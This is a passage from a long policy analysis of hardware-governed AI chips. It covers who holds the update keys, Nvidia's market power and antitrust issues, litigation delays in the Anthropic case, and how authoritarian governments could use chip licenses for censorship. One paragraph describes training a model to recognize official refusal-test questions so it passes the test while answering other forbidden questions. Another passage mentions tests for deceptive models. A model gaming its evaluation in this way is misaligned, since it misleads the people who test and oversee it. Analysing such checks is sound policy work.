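| Injunction, 26 March | 27 | 70% | 4 | 5 |
| Suspension refused, 8 April | 36 | 60% | 7 | 7 |
| Lin's final judgment, 27 August | 181 | None | 136 | 36 |
| D.C. Circuit decision, 25 September | 206 | None | 161 | 41 |

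A developer on the California timetable would have faced a month of disruption. On the D.C. Circuit's timetable, it would have had 14% of its chips left at oral argument on 19 May and none from the start of June, and the court would have ruled almost four months after that.

Anthropic stayed financially healthy through the same period. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and closed 17% above its offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It had told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026, but it could still train models and sell them to everyone else. A developer that lost the use of its chips would have no product and might still owe rent on them. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's capacity. At that rate, 206 days would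 cost about $8.5 billion, unless the contract excused payment. A startup would be bankrupt by the summer, and the few very rich companies that could perhaps survive would have lost their customers.

The D.C. Circuit might not have waited so long in such a case. A company about to close has a far better claim to emergency relief than one losing some contracts, and the phrase "relatively contained" would hardly fit. For a blatant cutoff, the 17 days that Lin took may be the better guide. (A ruleset that disabled every chip at once would still cost the company all 17.)

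A throttled developer would survive but might get no emergency relief, because a 20% slowdown looks like the contained financial harm that the D.C. Circuit allowed to continue for months. By the time the court ruled, the developer would have lost 41 days of output, which is most of a typical lead.

### Proof when nobody posts about it

Anthropic won in California largely because officials announced their motives. A licensing office that wanted to hurt a company could say nothing. Lin noted that the department could have enforced its ban on commerce by "quietly declining" to sign future contracts with companies that ignored it, which would have been much harder for a judge to establish.

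Delay can also make it harder to sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on challenging federal agencies, a company usually needs a final decision to challenge. Five agencies, including the Commerce Department, defeated one of Anthropic's claims because the record didn't show that their steps against Claude were final, although they still lost on the constitutional claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access "until further guidance". An application marked "under review" would raise a similar problem. The act lets courts order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but a judge must first decide that the delay is unreasonable.

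Under the same act, if the holder of a federal license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the license doesn't expire until the agency has made a final decision. An operating license from a federal agency would probably qualify. But a guarantee processor checks only signatures and dates, so the chip could stop while its owner still had a legally valid license. Congress could deal with this by requiring the office to issue short extensions automatically while an application is pending.

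### The limits of a procurement case

The government was Anthropic's customer, and Lin accepted that customers can normally choose their suppliers. Courts also give the government more room to react to the speech of its employees and contractors than to that of other citizens. Lin held that this didn't apply, because the blacklisting went far beyond ending a contract and was an exercise of sovereign power. Disabling chips that a developer owns and uses for its own business would be a much clearer exercise of sovereign power. The developer should therefore have a stronger claim than Anthropic had, unless Congress had written the chip law in broad national security terms and sent all challenges to a deferential court.

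Anthropic also had some leverage that another developer might lack. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model within weeks of the designation, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation. Lin treated this as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage, an argument that a company whose products no agency needed could not have made.

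The remedy would also work differently. The government appealed Lin's first injunction but did not ask for an emergency suspension of it, and Lin credited the injunction with preserving Anthropic's federal contracts. That injunction mostly ordered officials to stop doing something, whereas a developer with expired licenses would need a court to make officials sign new ones. A judge can hold an official who refuses in contempt, but the chips would stay disabled until somebody with a valid key signed.

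## What if the chip maker holds the update keys?

Anthropic's best claims, retaliation for speech and denial of due process, relied on constitutional limits that bind only the government. If a private vendor slowed a developer's chips, the developer could make neither claim. It would have to rely on competition law and its purchase contract, which the vendor would probably have written. This matters because the vendor will hold the update keys unless someone arranges otherwise.

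### Why the vendor is the default holder

Nvidia already signs the firmware for its data center chips. A guarantee processor would run firmware too, and someone would have to fix its bugs quickly. The vendor has the source code, the engineers and the signing equipment, so a government in a hurry would have little reason to set up a second organization to do the same job.

A regulator could keep the ruleset key and leave only the firmware to the vendor. That separation is weak if the vendor can issue firmware alone, because the vendor could then replace the signature checks, or leave the ruleset untouched and ship firmware that runs certain operations more slowly. Adding other signers would help only if the vendor needed their consent for firmware as well as rules.

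### Limits that vendors have already imposed

Nvidia has already sold chips that detect an unwanted workload and slow it down. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for its graphics cards. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would recognize specific attributes of the algorithm used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining efficiency by around 50%. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware kept owners from removing the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

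The limit failed within weeks because of Nvidia's mistake. According to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, a driver meant for developers contained internal code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. A later driver restored it, and cards shipped from mid-May required that driver. Nvidia also extended the limit to three other models, but promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it would apply only to newly made, labeled cards and "not to cards already purchased".

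Many customers welcomed the limiter, and Nvidia announced it openly. It also helped Nvidia's business, because on the same day the company launched a separate line of processors for professional miners. A vendor's ruleset for AI chips would probably also serve both a respectable purpose and the vendor's commercial interests.

The limiter was milder than a governed chip in one important way, though, because buyers could read about it before they paid. A ruleset that expires would let the vendor change the terms after the sale.

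Vendors also sell features through software activation. Intel once offered a $50 code that unlocked extra capacity in a cheap Pentium processor, and its later On Demand program unlocked features in its Xeon server chips. Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines reduces a virtual machine's performance in stages if the machine can't obtain a license. These are ordinary ways of charging different customers different prices, but the engineering is close to that of an operating license.

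### Nvidia's position

Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend on what they count. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's challengers, gives it about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia supplied 62% of the computing power shipped in 2025. The higher figure is probably closer to its share of chips on open sale, because Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design for their own data centers.

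In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products and had a gross margin of 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of those products.

Nvidia has put much of its profit into its own customers. Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) puts its equity holdings at $109.7 billion in October, about three times the $35.1 billion that NVIDIA (2026) reported for January. Mint's *How Nvidia’s investment juggernaut can jump from big to enormous* lists $30 billion in OpenAI and a commitment of up to $10 billion to Anthropic. The $30 billion bought about 3.6% of OpenAI, which was worth $840 billion after that funding round. The full Anthropic commitment would have bought less than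 3% of the company at its valuation then. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia turns $5B Intel stock bet into $30B windfall* reports that Nvidia also held about $21 billion of stock in SpaceX, which owns xAI, and $4.7 billion in the cloud company CoreWeave.

Critics call this circular funding, since the money can come back as chip orders. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replies that its contributions are a small fraction of the capital these developers need, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026). The small size of the stakes is reassuring about self-preferencing. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* describes a less reassuring commitment, under which Nvidia will provide up to $105 billion of credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio and might have to pay OpenAI's bills if OpenAI couldn't.

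In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says the site will keep working with other chip makers. The Justice Department is looking into whether owning the site would give Nvidia control over one of the main routes by which AI models reach developers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

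Those questions belong to a wider antitrust investigation that began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. By 2024 officials were investigating accusations that Nvidia delayed orders from customers who also bought rival chips and charged them more for networking equipment. Nvidia denied the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have more recently explored whether customers got larger allocations of AI chips if they also bought Nvidia's networking equipment and processors based on technology from the startup Groq. The Justice Department has not filed a case and may never file one. Authorities in the EU, Britain, France, South Korea and China have also opened inquiries, but Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of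 Concentrated Power*, judged that antitrust efforts had largely stalled.

The closest the chip market has come to a licensing dispute so far is over allocation. When chips are scarce, the vendor decides who gets them first, and customers can't easily tell whether the order is fair. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia acknowledged favoring customers it thought would use the chips quickly. That rule is sensible, but it leaves a lot to Nvidia's judgment.

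### When would throttling a rival pay?

Suppose a vendor owns part of one AI developer, the affiliate, and can slow the chips of a competing one. Throttling the competitor pays if

s × D > L + P

where s is the vendor's ownership share in the affiliate, D is the profit that moves to the affiliate, L is the chip profit the vendor loses when customers leave, and P is the expected penalty (the chance of a penalty times its size).

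The figures in this example are invented and cover one year. The vendor owns 4% of the affiliate, and throttling the rival raises the affiliate's profit by $10 billion, so the vendor's share is $0.4 billion. The rival and a few alarmed customers move $4 billion of chip orders elsewhere, which costs the vendor $3 billion at a 75% margin. A 5% chance of a $20 billion penalty adds an expected cost of $1 billion. Throttling therefore leaves the vendor $3.6 billion worse off on average. It would need to own more than 40% of the affiliate to profit from throttling.

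In the table, the ownership share and the customers' alternatives vary. If chips are sold out, the vendor loses nothing when a customer leaves, because it can sell those chips to someone else.

| Case | Vendor's share of diverted profit | Chip profit lost | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% stake, customers can leave | $0.4bn | $3bn | $1bn | Loses $3.6bn |
| Full ownership, customers can leave | $10bn | $3bn | $1bn | Gains $6bn |
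| 4% stake, chips sold out | $0.4bn | 0 | $1bn | Loses $0.6bn |
| 20% stake, chips sold out | $2bn | 0 | $1bn | Gains $1bn |
| 4% stake, chips sold out, detection very unlikely | $0.4bn | 0 | $0.1bn | Gains $0.3bn |

For Nvidia the costs could be much larger than in the example. At October's rate, losing 1% of its data center sales would cost it about $3.2 billion of gross profit a year. To recover that through its 3.6% stake in OpenAI, it would need to move about $90 billion a year of profit to OpenAI. That stake alone therefore gives Nvidia little reason to sabotage OpenAI's competitors, most of which are also its customers.

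The credit support changes the calculation somewhat. If hurting a rival lowered the chance of a full $105 billion payout by one percentage point, that would be worth $1.05 billion. This is more than the $0.4 billion from the stake in the example, and enough to turn the third row into a gain.

The condition is much easier to meet when the vendor owns the favored business outright. Google has begun selling its AI chips to outsiders, and it competes with some of the likely buyers through its Gemini models. If Google alone held the update keys for those chips, its position would resemble the one in the second row. Nvidia fully owns its networking business, so its strongest temptation is probably to use chip rules against rival hardware. In one version of flexHEG, the guarantee processor would sit in the network interface controller, a part that Nvidia also makes. A vendor could declare that only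 its own controllers were secure enough for governed chips, and that might be true for a few years.

The formula leaves out pride, ideology and fear of a future competitor, and a chief executive may act on those even when it loses money. It also leaves out the rival's response. A rival that discovered the throttle would sue and tell every other customer.

### What holds Nvidia back

Nvidia has publicly opposed the strongest form of this power. In 2025, after American officials allowed it to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He compared hardware kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a 1993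 encryption chip designed to let the US government decrypt messages with keys held in escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' confidence. He also likened a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

The argument about a single point of failure is good, and it applies fully to a vendor that holds the only key. It is weaker against designs with several signers and published rules, because Reber was mainly attacking secret controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. He accepted software tools that users control. Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas clouds. These customers know about it but can't refuse it if they want the chips. The mining limiter also involved a small degree of remote control, though Nvidia could argue with some justification that a disclosed limit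 on one use differs from a switch that turns the whole chip off.

A promise like this is easy to check only while the mechanism doesn't exist. If a law required one, customers could not tell from the promise how Nvidia would use it. Nvidia would still have a reputation to protect, because a proven case of sabotage would frighten foreign governments and every large cloud company. But concern for its reputation would deter conspicuous abuse more than a slightly delayed renewal.

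Rival chips and customers' own designs are a stronger restraint. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says its chip business would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion if it were a separate company, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, more than doubled its quarterly data center revenue to $6.7 billion. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has hired a Google chip veteran while it considers designing its own chips.

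These alternatives take years to build and don't yet make it easy for customers to leave Nvidia. Huxiu reports that even the cloud companies with their own chips still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products. Mint reports that Nvidia's biggest customers were told to expect price increases of more than 15% on many AI servers. Customers who could easily leave would not normally face such increases. The largest buyers could still retaliate if Nvidia throttled their chips, since a few of them account for over half of its data center sales, but a startup that rents a thousand chips from a small cloud company could not.

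### What competition law says

European law restricts self-preferencing more than American law does. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting competing ones. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. It found Google's conduct unlawful in the circumstances, which included Google's dominance in search and rivals' inability to effectively replace the traffic it sent them. The court did not hold that a dominant company must always treat competitors as well as itself. A developer with a data center full of one vendor's chips could similarly argue that it depends on that vendor.

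The same treaty article also bars a dominant company from giving equivalent customers unequal terms that put some at a competitive disadvantage. That rule may fit Nvidia better, because OpenAI and Anthropic are its customers and it owns only a very small share of each.

The Google case took almost fourteen years from the opening of formal proceedings to the final judgment, and the fine equals less than four days of Nvidia's recent profit. EU fines can reach 10% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, which would be about $46 billion for Nvidia at October's rate. A large penalty is therefore possible, even if it would come late.

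The EU's Digital Markets Act was meant to avoid such delays. It sets rules in advance for designated "gatekeepers", including a ban on favoring their own services in rankings, so the Commission doesn't have to prove harm case by case. But the Act covers only listed services, such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. AI chips aren't on the list, so the Commission would have to reach a chip vendor through a listed service that the vendor provides.

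American courts seldom require a monopolist to help its competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon had given poor service to rival phone companies that used its network. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), it had ruled against a ski company that ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival and refused to sell that rival its lift tickets even at full price. Throttling chips that a customer has already bought looks more like *Aspen Skiing*, since the vendor would be abandoning a profitable relationship to cause harm. But the ski company was protecting its own monopoly. A vendor that slowed one AI developer to help another might defeat the claim by persuading a court that it had no monopoly in AI models to protect.

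*Lorain Journal* (1951) is a better precedent for the allegations that Nvidia punishes customers for buying rival chips. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. If a vendor delayed license renewals for data centers that installed a competitor's chips, an antitrust lawyer would probably start with this case.

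In *Trinko*, the Court saw less need for antitrust law partly because telecom regulators already supervised Verizon. A chip vendor could likewise argue that oversight by a compute regulator should keep antitrust courts out. Congress could add a clause preserving antitrust claims, but the telecom law in *Trinko* had such a clause and the plaintiffs still lost. A specific ban on discriminatory updates would be safer.

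### When vendor and government act together

A government can make throttling profitable by offering the vendor a favor. If the favor is worth G, throttling pays when s × D + G > L + P. In the first row of the table, the vendor lost $4 billion in chip profit and expected penalties. An export approval worth $5 billion in profit would more than cover that, even if the vendor owned no part of the affiliate. The government can also lower the expected penalty by not enforcing antitrust law. The vendor might go along reluctantly, or it might propose the arrangement itself.

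Such a scheme would also blur who was responsible. The official could say that the vendor runs the licensing system, and the vendor could say that it was following guidance. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf, so a targeted developer could still have a constitutional claim, but it would need evidence of the pressure.

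A reported episode from 2025 shows how close a vendor can get to its regulators. The Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center operator, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a New York Times report of 9 November 2026, summarized in NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators in August 2025 to ask about the case. He wrote that Jeff Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had authorized the contact. The investigators declined to meet him. Some of them feared the contact could compromise the inquiry, because they had not ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*.

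Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that staff were then told to send any request involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. People familiar with the matter said this restriction applied only to Nvidia. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, and later took over the case as a criminal investigation. Other agencies reportedly proposed trade restrictions on Megaspeed, but Commerce did not act on the proposal.

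None of this proves that Nvidia's contact caused the transfer. Prosecutors often want a parallel inquiry to stop so it doesn't interfere with theirs, and a criminal case is unlikely to benefit the target. Kessler told the investigators to follow the rules, and a Commerce official said he never ordered them to share information or meet Nvidia. Commerce says it followed its regulations. Nvidia says it contacts officials to provide information and seek guidance. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities, and by Nvidia, found no violations.

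Nvidia's ties to the White House are better documented. Eastland reports that in late 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed a measure from the annual defense bill. The measure would have given American companies priority over buyers in China for advanced chips. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia stock. When Huang resigned in November 2026, after admitting to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, Trump helped arrange his return eleven days later. Nvidia's influence has limits, though. Trump's Justice Department is still investigating the company, and NDTV found no indication that Trump is involved in that inquiry. Congress was also preparing to pass chip restrictions that the industry had resisted.

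The timing of the Megaspeed report is discouraging for anyone trying to detect collusion over update keys. A newspaper made Teter's email public fifteen months after he sent it. Ninety-day licenses would have come up for renewal five times in that period.

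## How could an authoritarian government use governed chips at home?

The New York Times eventually published Teter's email, and Anthropic could sue the officials who blacklisted it. In a country without a free press or independent courts, a targeted developer would have neither kind of help. "Capture" may be the wrong word there, because the government can write censorship into law as an official purpose of the chip rules. No government is known to control its citizens' use of AI through chips, so this section combines a hypothetical mechanism with things governments already do by other means.

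### Getting the keys

A government with its own chip industry can order manufacturers to build in a guarantee processor and hand over the keys, without asking any other country. China is closest to having that option. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

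Other governments might receive a key along with the chips they import. Aarne and Petrie mention that each chip could need an operating license from the government of the country where it runs. They think this would help against smuggling and malicious use, but warn that the government could abuse its power over individual users. A manufacturer that sold this design everywhere would give that power to every government whose country bought it.

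A government could also demand a key as a condition of import, though none is publicly known to have done so. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it asked for an explanation and supporting documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator claimed that American experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia denies. Any importing country could reasonably worry about a shutdown switch under foreign control. Either removing the switch or giving the importing government control of it would remove that worry.

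Beijing has also decided which companies get American chips. In January 2026 it limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 to "necessary" and "special" circumstances such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Later that month it approved purchases of more than 400,000 chips by three companies, and The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* reported that its criteria were unclear. The first sizable deliveries, about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent, came only that summer. Tom's Hardware reports that China's state planning agency approves each purchase individually. Companies must say how many chips they need and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

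These controls seem mainly meant to protect Chinese chip makers and guard against American backdoors, and none of the reports suggests that officials used them against political opponents. But officials already judge what buyers want the chips for. That review now mostly ends at delivery, and with operating licenses officials could repeat it every ninety days.

### What the chips could check

The simplest rule would let only approved owners use AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a license that names one device's permanent ID and expires after a set amount of computation. They also describe a cap on how many chips can connect to each other, which a regulator could adjust to match the owner's permissions. For example, a government could let a hospital analyze scans on 500 chips but stop it from connecting them to train a language model. The hardware can't identify who is behind the registered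 owner, so front companies would be an obvious way around the rule.

The government could also allow only approved models to run. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar restriction as a defense against malicious use, in which chips would run only particular models with their protections switched on. A regulator would compute a hash of each approved model, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and sign a list of these hashes. When an operator loaded a model, the guarantee processor would compute its hash and block the model if the hash wasn't on the list.

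This check would be hard to fool, and it would catch modified models as well as foreign ones. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Retraining changes the file, so that version would fail the check. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (Davidad), who helped propose the design, describes a related control that would let someone run a model but not fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). He wants countries to be able to share powerful models safely, but a censor could use the same control to keep a model's refusals in place.

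A strict list would also stop research, because every experimental model is new. The government would probably need a second kind of license for trusted laboratories, and everyone else could use their chips to run AI but not to develop it.

Proving that a model refuses banned topics is harder. China already requires such refusals without relying on hardware. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A February 2024 document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee sets a test for part of this. Developers draw at least 300 questions at random from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5%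 of another set that it should answer.

A governed chip could attest that a specific model took this test and what it scored. Aarne and Petrie propose rules that would require models to pass tests for deceptive behavior. Davidad proposes a stricter version, in which a model's weights would stay encrypted during training until it passed, while a second AI system on the same chips searched for weaknesses. A government could replace the safety questions with political ones without new hardware.

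A passing score still wouldn't prove that the model always refuses. Suppose it just reaches the 95% needed to pass, and each rewording of a forbidden question independently has a 5% chance of getting an answer. After 14 attempts, a user would have a 51% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts aren't independent, and some tricks work much better than others. A developer could also train the model to recognize the official questions, so that it passes the test but still answers other forbidden questions.

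A security service would probably find reports on who is training which models most useful. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that sign measurements of the computation in a training run, and software that might recognize large training runs by the number of chips, their steady activity and the way they communicate. If the government also had a registry of chip owners, it would know which organizations were building their own models and roughly how large those models were. Owners could hide some of this by adding irrelevant computation or splitting the work among several sites. Checking the training data would be harder, because each chip in a large run may process only part of it.

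| Demand | What the hardware could check | What it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved owners | The device's ID and a valid license | Who really controls the owner |
| Only approved models | Whether the model's fingerprint is on the list | What people do with an approved model's answers |
| Refusal of banned topics | One model's score on an official test | How the model responds to questions outside the test |
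| Reports on training | The amount of computation, the number of chips, and probably whether it is AI work | Why someone is training the model, or any work done on ungoverned chips |

### Purpose and content

The guarantee processor can't determine what a computation is for. Aarne and Petrie say that a chip would have difficulty detecting even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone dropped packages or bombs. This limits what safety rules can do and might seem to limit repression equally.

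It limits censorship less, because a censor often doesn't care about purpose. China censors discussion of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square whether a student, a historian or an activist raises the subject. The content alone triggers the rule, and the content passes through the chip.

To block forbidden political arguments, the chip would still have to recognize them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that simple detectors on the guarantee processor might be able to block some risky biological data. Genetic sequences have a regular format, which makes them easier to detect than political arguments written in ordinary text. Recognizing those arguments would take a capable AI model, which would use some of the accelerator's computing power, and people would turn to code words, as Chinese internet users have done for years. However, a government that worries more about dissent than about the quality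 of its AI services could tolerate many false positives, which a safety regulator has to keep rare.

A trusted third party could in principle tell the chip about the context of a request. Aarne and Petrie point out that this party would then have discretion over enforcement. In an authoritarian country, that party would probably be the security service.

### The designers' safeguards where refusal is punished

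FlexHEG's designers expected some of these objections. Aarne and Petrie want enforcement only on specialized AI chips, never on personal communication devices. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming GPUs, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. These limits would help by keeping the mechanism out of phones and laptops. But a chatbot used on a phone normally runs in a data center, so rules on the chips there could censor the conversation without any controls on the phone. A government that wanted more control could also extend the rules to more chips, because it would decide which chips count as AI chips.

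The next safeguard is the user's right to know about a demand and refuse it. Davidad's specification would also add technical protections against secret monitoring. No future firmware update could turn the chip into a covert surveillance tool, and every function would have to work in a data center where data can flow in but not out.

Russia's SORM system shows why covert access matters. Since the 1990s, Russian telecom operators have had to install equipment that gives the Federal Security Service (FSB) direct access to communications. Officers need a court order to listen, but they don't have to show it to the operator. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this system violated the right to privacy, partly because Russian rules prohibited logging interceptions, which left supervisors no way to discover illegal ones. A chip built to Davidad's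 specification would improve on this, since its owner would at least know about each demand and could tell someone.

The chip's owner is usually a cloud company, though, and the person typing a question is its customer. Nothing in the hardware would require the company to tell the customer what it had verified. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an attestation might show only that a device has always complied with a given ruleset. That doesn't help the public if the ruleset is repressive. Such limited proof might make companies more willing to accept censorship, because they could prove compliance without showing officials their models.

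The proposal itself also limits the right to refuse. Aarne and Petrie write that verification regimes would generally need the threat of some non-technical punishment to "compel users to verify". That is sensible when the demand is legitimate and a court can strike down demands that are not. Without such a court, the chip's owner must either comply or be punished. If the government also issues the operating licenses, the punishment could be automatic.

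Refusing a government's demand does sometimes work. In 2017 the FSB demanded the keys to decrypt Telegram messages, and the company refused. Russia ordered the app blocked in 2018. The block disrupted millions of unrelated internet addresses, but many people kept using Telegram, and the authorities lifted the ban in 2020. Telegram could hold out because its staff and servers were outside Russia. A company with a data center in the country would have much more to lose.

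Voluntary tools can also become compulsory without a dictatorship. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence appears to be the location software that TRT World described in December 2025 as an optional update. Nvidia later required some customers to use it. The company had a defensible reason, and an authoritarian government would probably claim to have one too.

The strongest safeguard is to require several states to sign every change to the ruleset, so that one government can't use it to impose political censorship. Any one of several states could also be allowed to issue the license that keeps a chip running, so that one government's refusal wouldn't shut it down. But these safeguards would cover only chips under the treaty. They wouldn't stop a government from putting its own rules into domestically made chips, or from arresting someone who used a foreign license to get around a domestic refusal.

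Aarne and Petrie want owners to be able to voluntarily bind their chips to a rule for a limited time, to reassure others about their plans. This could give a government another way to avoid needing the other signers' approval, because it could order every data center to make such a commitment and renew it. Chips could be designed to refuse commitments that mention particular models or subjects, but this would also block some useful safety commitments.

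A requirement for other signers' consent may also come too late. Davidad expects the mechanism might begin with one country or a few and become more multilateral later, so he wants the signers to be able to change the group's membership. A government that held the only key at the start would have to agree to share it. He also wants some updates to restrict future rules irreversibly, so that signers can make credible promises. If the sole signer could use that feature to require approved models forever, even a democratic successor might be unable to remove the requirement.

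Exporting countries could refuse to supply local keys to repressive governments, but they would struggle to predict how a government will behave years later. The US Commerce Department has had trouble with simpler judgments. In 2026 it cleared a Chinese firm called New Matrix to assemble Nvidia chips into servers, and a New York Times reporter found that the firm's listed address was an empty shell, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

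### Would this add much to existing surveillance?

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that an agency monitoring AI chips could learn a great deal about companies and the population, and might control which AI work goes ahead. But they note that authoritarian governments already use facial recognition and internet censorship, and say that what hardware mechanisms would add is "unclear". Aarne and Petrie are more confident that chips that only verify wouldn't significantly increase a government's ability to abuse its power, because existing technology already makes surveillance relatively easy. Neither paper examines a particular country, so these are judgments rather than findings.

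An authoritarian government probably doesn't need governed chips to control public AI services. China registers and tests chatbots without them, and a government that can send police into a data center doesn't need a guarantee processor to make a cloud company obey. Such a government can also already stop large independent training projects easily, by refusing to let them buy the thousands of chips they need.

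China's 2023 rules exempt organizations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A law office that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server has no service to register, and its questions never cross a network where equipment like SORM could intercept them. If the server's chips ran only models on an approved list, the government could restrict which models the office uses. The list wouldn't restrict someone running a smaller model on a laptop or gaming card, so the added control would fall mainly on universities, companies and other organizations that own AI servers. They could also avoid the list by using their older ungoverned chips for some years.

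The effect would also vary with a government's technical ability. China already has the engineers and institutions to control AI without new hardware. A government with few engineers would gain more from imported chips with a working license system, because it wouldn't have to build its own. Surveillance systems have spread this way before, as when Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan adopted interception systems modeled on SORM. But countries like these have few AI data centers, and many of their citizens use models that run abroad. Their governments would still have to block foreign services, as some already do during internet shutdowns, and a license key for domestic chips wouldn't help with that.

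## Could an independent agency be trusted with update authority?

Democracies have long given technical powers to independent agencies to keep governments from using those powers against their opponents. The head of government can't dismiss the leaders of such an agency over a disagreement. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended that protection for most American agencies. An American chip regulator would therefore probably answer to the president, as the office that licenses chip exports already does.

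### Export licensing under the president

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips may be exported, which is the closest existing power to update authority. The Secretary of Commerce and the under secretary who runs the bureau serve at the president's pleasure. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to satisfy earlier limits. It reversed the decision in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government got 25%. The department rewrote its rules to match in January 2026.

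The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for license applications. The administration avoided both problems by collecting the 25% as an import tariff, since the chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China.

It would be a stretch to call this capture. The money went to the Treasury, and there is a respectable case for selling to China. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that tight controls gave Chinese suppliers an opening. But a president did set a price for licenses in dealings with one company, and nobody outside the executive branch had to agree. (By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, Eastland reports, though it still made $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced chips in the region.)

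Officials can also loosen a rule by not enforcing it. According to Townhall, the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era measure that would have extended chip restrictions to countries around the world, and moved to rescind it.

Since 19 November 2026 the department has also been able to regulate some uses of chips that someone already owns. A data center operator abroad may need a license if it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. This is in effect an operating license, but no hardware enforces it.

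Courts have little say over export control decisions because the export control statute exempts those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. If Congress added domestic operating licenses to that statute without changing the exemption, chip owners would lose the Act's protections against slow renewals.

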